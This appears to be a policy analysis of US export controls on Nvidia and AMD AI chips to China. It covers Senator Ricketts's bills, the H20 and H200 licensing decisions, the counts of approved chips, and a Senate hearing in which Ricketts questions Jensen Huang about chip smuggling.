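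After the pause, BIS could license covered chips again, but only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice and a copy of the application. It would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in installed compute. An official who took Military-Civil Fusion seriously would struggle to make the first certification. But the bill as introduced gives Congress no special power to reject a license, so lawmakers who objected would have to pass an ordinary bill, which the president could veto.

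Much of OVERWATCH's wording matches Ricketts's SAFE Chips Act. The two bills share three thresholds for speed and density, the interconnect threshold, the clause on "substantially similar" chips, the parent-company rule and the exemption for chips not meant for data centers. Ricketts may not be the source, because the U.S. Senate text of Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority, has the same speed and density thresholds, along with the 1,400 memory threshold that OVERWATCH uses. The SAFE Chips Act differs in that it would bar all licenses above the level of the H20, while OVERWATCH would bar them only for the restricted group. By cosponsoring OVERWATCH, Ricketts backed a bill that could let H200s into China.

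### The 2027 defense bill

Supporters attached the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Senate bill would include OVERWATCH. The bill was also to include the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips they ship abroad.

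*Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the ban on the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, had been shortened from two years to 18 months. The April text set no end date for refusing licenses for restricted chips. Its closest provision to a two-year limit was a 24-month wait before BIS could change the definitions. If the defense bill kept that structure, the ban would last at least 18 months. But Banks's office described the bill as extending the prohibition "for 18 months", which suggests that the ban might expire then.

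To address chip renting, the July version would also require Commerce to certify, before approving exports of less advanced chips, that they would not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties. Faisal says McCormick, one of Ricketts's original cosponsors, backed language aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centers.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions, Mills (2026) reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to leave the provisions out to avoid harming the American chip industry. The procedure is also open to fair criticism. Few members will vote down an entire defense bill over export rules, so the provisions may receive less scrutiny than they would alone.

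Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee where the SAFE Chips Act stalled, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed and reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Congress could release the combined text within days, but both chambers would still have to pass it and Trump would have to sign it.

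## Ricketts on Nvidia's chip sales to China

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but by December it had approved sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast. Ricketts responded with legislation and said little in public about either decision. A year later, he attacked Nvidia directly at a Senate hearing, accusing its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of dishonesty about smuggling.

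### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay under the October 2023 export limits. On April 9, 2025, U.S. officials told the company that it would need a license to sell the chip in China. The requirement halted sales, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. By mid-July, the administration had promised to grant licenses. In August, Trump confirmed that, in exchange for the licenses, Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would do the same for its MI308 chip.

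The payment was legally questionable because the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also did nothing for security, since giving the Treasury a share of the price does not change whether a chip could help China's army. Ricketts does not appear to have commented publicly on the April block or the August deal. The SAFE Chips Act set its limits just above the H20, so he was evidently willing to leave decisions about that chip to licensing officials.

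On December 8, 2025, four days after Ricketts introduced the bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive a 25% share. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. A group of Democratic senators condemned the decision the same day. Ricketts does not appear to have issued his own response, so his opposition to H200 sales is on record mainly through bills.

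Even that record is mixed, since he has backed one bill that would ban H200 sales to China and another that could allow them. Ricketts had presented the SAFE Chips Act as Trump's own policy, which let him ask for a ban while siding with the president. He could no longer do both after Trump loosened the restrictions on December 8. He has kept pressing for restrictions but does not seem to have said publicly that Trump was wrong to loosen them.

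The January 2026 BIS rule implemented Trump's announcement. Exporters must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and they may ship to China no more than half the volume of a product that they sell to U.S. customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. When the chips arrive from factories in Taiwan for testing, the government collects its 25% as a tariff, an arrangement meant to avoid the ban on export taxes. Because the cap is a share of U.S. sales, it sets no fixed limit on how many chips China can buy.

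### How many chips the government approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records on November 19, 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported.

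The entries in the U.S. records read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Elizabeth Warren told the Banking Committee in December that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", according to Decoding Fox News' partial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (2026). If she was relying on these records, she was treating approvals as sales and counting AMD's chips as Nvidia's.

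Nvidia's chip sales to China also depend on Beijing. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that October. Beijing reportedly cleared a first batch of H200s in late January 2026, but it is unclear how many have entered the country since.

The approvals could still matter a lot because Huawei makes so few chips. An H200 does 16-bit arithmetic at roughly 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B300. If every approved chip were an H200, the licenses would cover about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice Feith's higher estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026. If every approved chip were an H20, the licenses would cover between 50,000 and 60,000 B300-equivalents, slightly less than his lower estimate. The true figure is probably in between, and nobody can narrow it much without knowing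 which chips each license covers.

Ricketts's argument about Military-Civil Fusion is stronger because the buyers include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. But Inquisitr noted that the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, and being on the list doesn't prove that the army has used the chips.

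There is also some doubt about how carefully officials reviewed the applications. Kessler pressed his staff at BIS to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS did not approve most of the chips that companies requested, but case-by-case review provides very little protection if the head of the agency wants the cases finished quickly.

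### The case for selling

Huang (2026) told the Banking Committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Ricketts wants that too, for every country except China and the other adversaries. Huang would include China, but only for older chips and only where the government permits the sale. He also accepts that American buyers should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than buyers in any other country.

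The administration has made a similar argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that "America's most advanced chips must go to U.S. SI innovators". SI stands for superintelligence, the term Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use instead of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Ricketts would agree about the most advanced chips, but he and the White House disagree about whether the H200 is old enough to sell.

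The "addiction" would come mostly from software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its own set of tools, and must rework CUDA code before it will run on Huawei's processors. A Chinese laboratory that can buy Nvidia's older chips has little reason to do that work. Huawei then loses revenue and the users who would have found faults in its software. Nvidia earns money it can spend on research, and the Treasury receives its share.

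Chinese companies still seem to want American chips, since exporters would hardly have sought licenses for 3.4 million of them without expecting buyers. But that demand survived the H20 block and years of earlier restrictions, so refusing sales had not driven Chinese developers away from Nvidia. Whether they stay dependent on Nvidia is also partly up to Beijing, which discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s they wanted. If China means to replace its foreign suppliers eventually, as Chhabra argued, older Nvidia chips would keep its laboratories running in the meantime.

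The claim that Nvidia's sales slow Huawei depends on each imported chip replacing a Huawei chip. That seems unlikely at present, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. It can sell everything it makes, so it loses little when its customers also buy from Nvidia, and China gets both companies' chips. The argument would be much stronger if Chinese factories caught up and Huawei had to compete for buyers.

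Calling the H200 "older" can also mislead, because it is only one generation behind Blackwell. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Feith says Huawei has yet to match the H100. The H200 would therefore be better than anything a Chinese laboratory could buy at home.

Revenue is the most straightforward benefit, but if Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, the gain is smaller than it looks because a chip sold to China mostly replaces a sale to another customer. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Huang why Nvidia had supplied a Singapore company when American firms wanted the same chips. Huang answered that America "doesn't represent 100% of the world's computing market", according to Decoding Fox News' transcript of the hearing's second hour. That is true, but it doesn't explain which customers should wait when chips are short.

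### Smuggling and rented compute

A license policy covers only exporters who apply for licenses. Tim Scott opened the Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, 2026, by describing reports that smugglers were diverting chips to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using other chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) contains his full statement.

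When Scott asked whether smuggling was taking place, Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies, so a server may change hands several times after Nvidia sells the chips. Huang also told the senators he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

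One of those customers was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Van Hollen, citing Bloomberg, said it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware after it began growing quickly in 2023. Warren said some of its chips were reportedly turning up in a Shanghai data center project. Huang said in a written statement that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so.

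Nvidia bases its denial on site visits. Its staff compared the equipment in Megaspeed's data centers with what Nvidia had shipped, and Huang testified that they found no evidence to support the claims. Such a count could catch missing chips at the sites Nvidia knows about. It is much less useful for affiliates, and Huang admitted to Van Hollen that Nvidia was learning about those from media reports "just as you are". When Van Hollen asked about Blackwell chips in China, Huang said Nvidia could not yet draw any conclusions.

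Smuggling is a better argument for enforcement than for either side's choice of which chips to license. Supporters of sales can cite it as proof that denial doesn't work, but legal H200 sales would not remove the reason to smuggle Blackwells, which the administration also refuses to sell. Smugglers also don't pay the 25% or comply with the 50% cap.

Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps verify where its chips are. Huang conceded that not every customer or country would accept it.

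Remote access is harder to police because the chips never move. Andy Kim pressed Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military. "Obviously they're not my customers," Huang said of those users, and he called identifying them "a real problem for the world". A cloud company could identify them better than a chipmaker could, since it has their account details and payment records.

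### Ricketts questions Huang

Ricketts concentrated on what Huang had said about smuggling and when. He said Megaspeed "isn't just a customer" but "an official Nvidia cloud partner", according to *GOP Senator Flat Out Tells Jensen Huang ‘I Don’t Believe a Word’* (Bahney, 2026). He asked whether Huang had known that officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips. "I believe so," Huang answered, and began to explain that Nvidia had visited the sites and found no evidence. Ricketts cut him off and told him to turn over the relevant documents.

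Ricketts then went through Huang's earlier assurances. In May 2025, Huang had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. More recently, he had called data centers that use smuggled chips a "dead end". According to Ricketts, Huang had also told committee members in person that smuggling was not an issue, and had acknowledged the reports only that Monday, three days before the hearing.

The May 2025 statement is the hardest of these to defend because, Warren said, the *New York Times* had already put chip smuggling on its front page. Huang might have been entitled to doubt the reports, but that is different from telling the public that there was no evidence. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) shows that Warren had questioned Nvidia's statements about diversion in writing six months before the hearing,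 citing recent criminal cases. Being badly wrong about one's customers is not a crime, and none of this establishes that Huang knew his statements were false.

Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and added that the suspected diversion threatened America's military advantage and the safety of its troops. He also said that the uncertainty around Nvidia put pension funds and retirement accounts at risk. But the export limits he supports could also cost Nvidia's shareholders money. He said that he and Huang agreed on building out the American AI "stack" around the world, and that Huang's conduct was undermining the effort. This objection was more telling, because Ricketts's policy for third countries relies on sellers knowing their buyers and so needs a chipmaker that Congress can trust.

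Ricketts called on the Senate to subpoena members of Nvidia's board to find out what they knew about Huang's personal relationships, his departure as chief executive and his return. This matters for exports because Huang had an undisclosed affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Asked whether he had misled the board, Huang said, "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company." He denied giving her sensitive information and said he had not believed she was a spy.

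Warren also blamed Trump's Commerce Department, accusing it of clearing Nvidia's exports and reportedly silencing investigators looking into Megaspeed. In the exchange that Bahney reported, Ricketts directed his criticism at Huang. But Nvidia needed the administration's permission for every H200 it sold legally to China, and Huang's honesty about smugglers doesn't determine whether granting that permission was wise.

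Nvidia said afterward that Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws". A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. That counts in Nvidia's favor, but less so if nobody has investigated closely. Huang told Warren he could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators were nevertheless examining whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

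During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation into Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its documents. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department approved the sales, in case he fails to appear on December 17, when Ricketts will have a chance to question him.
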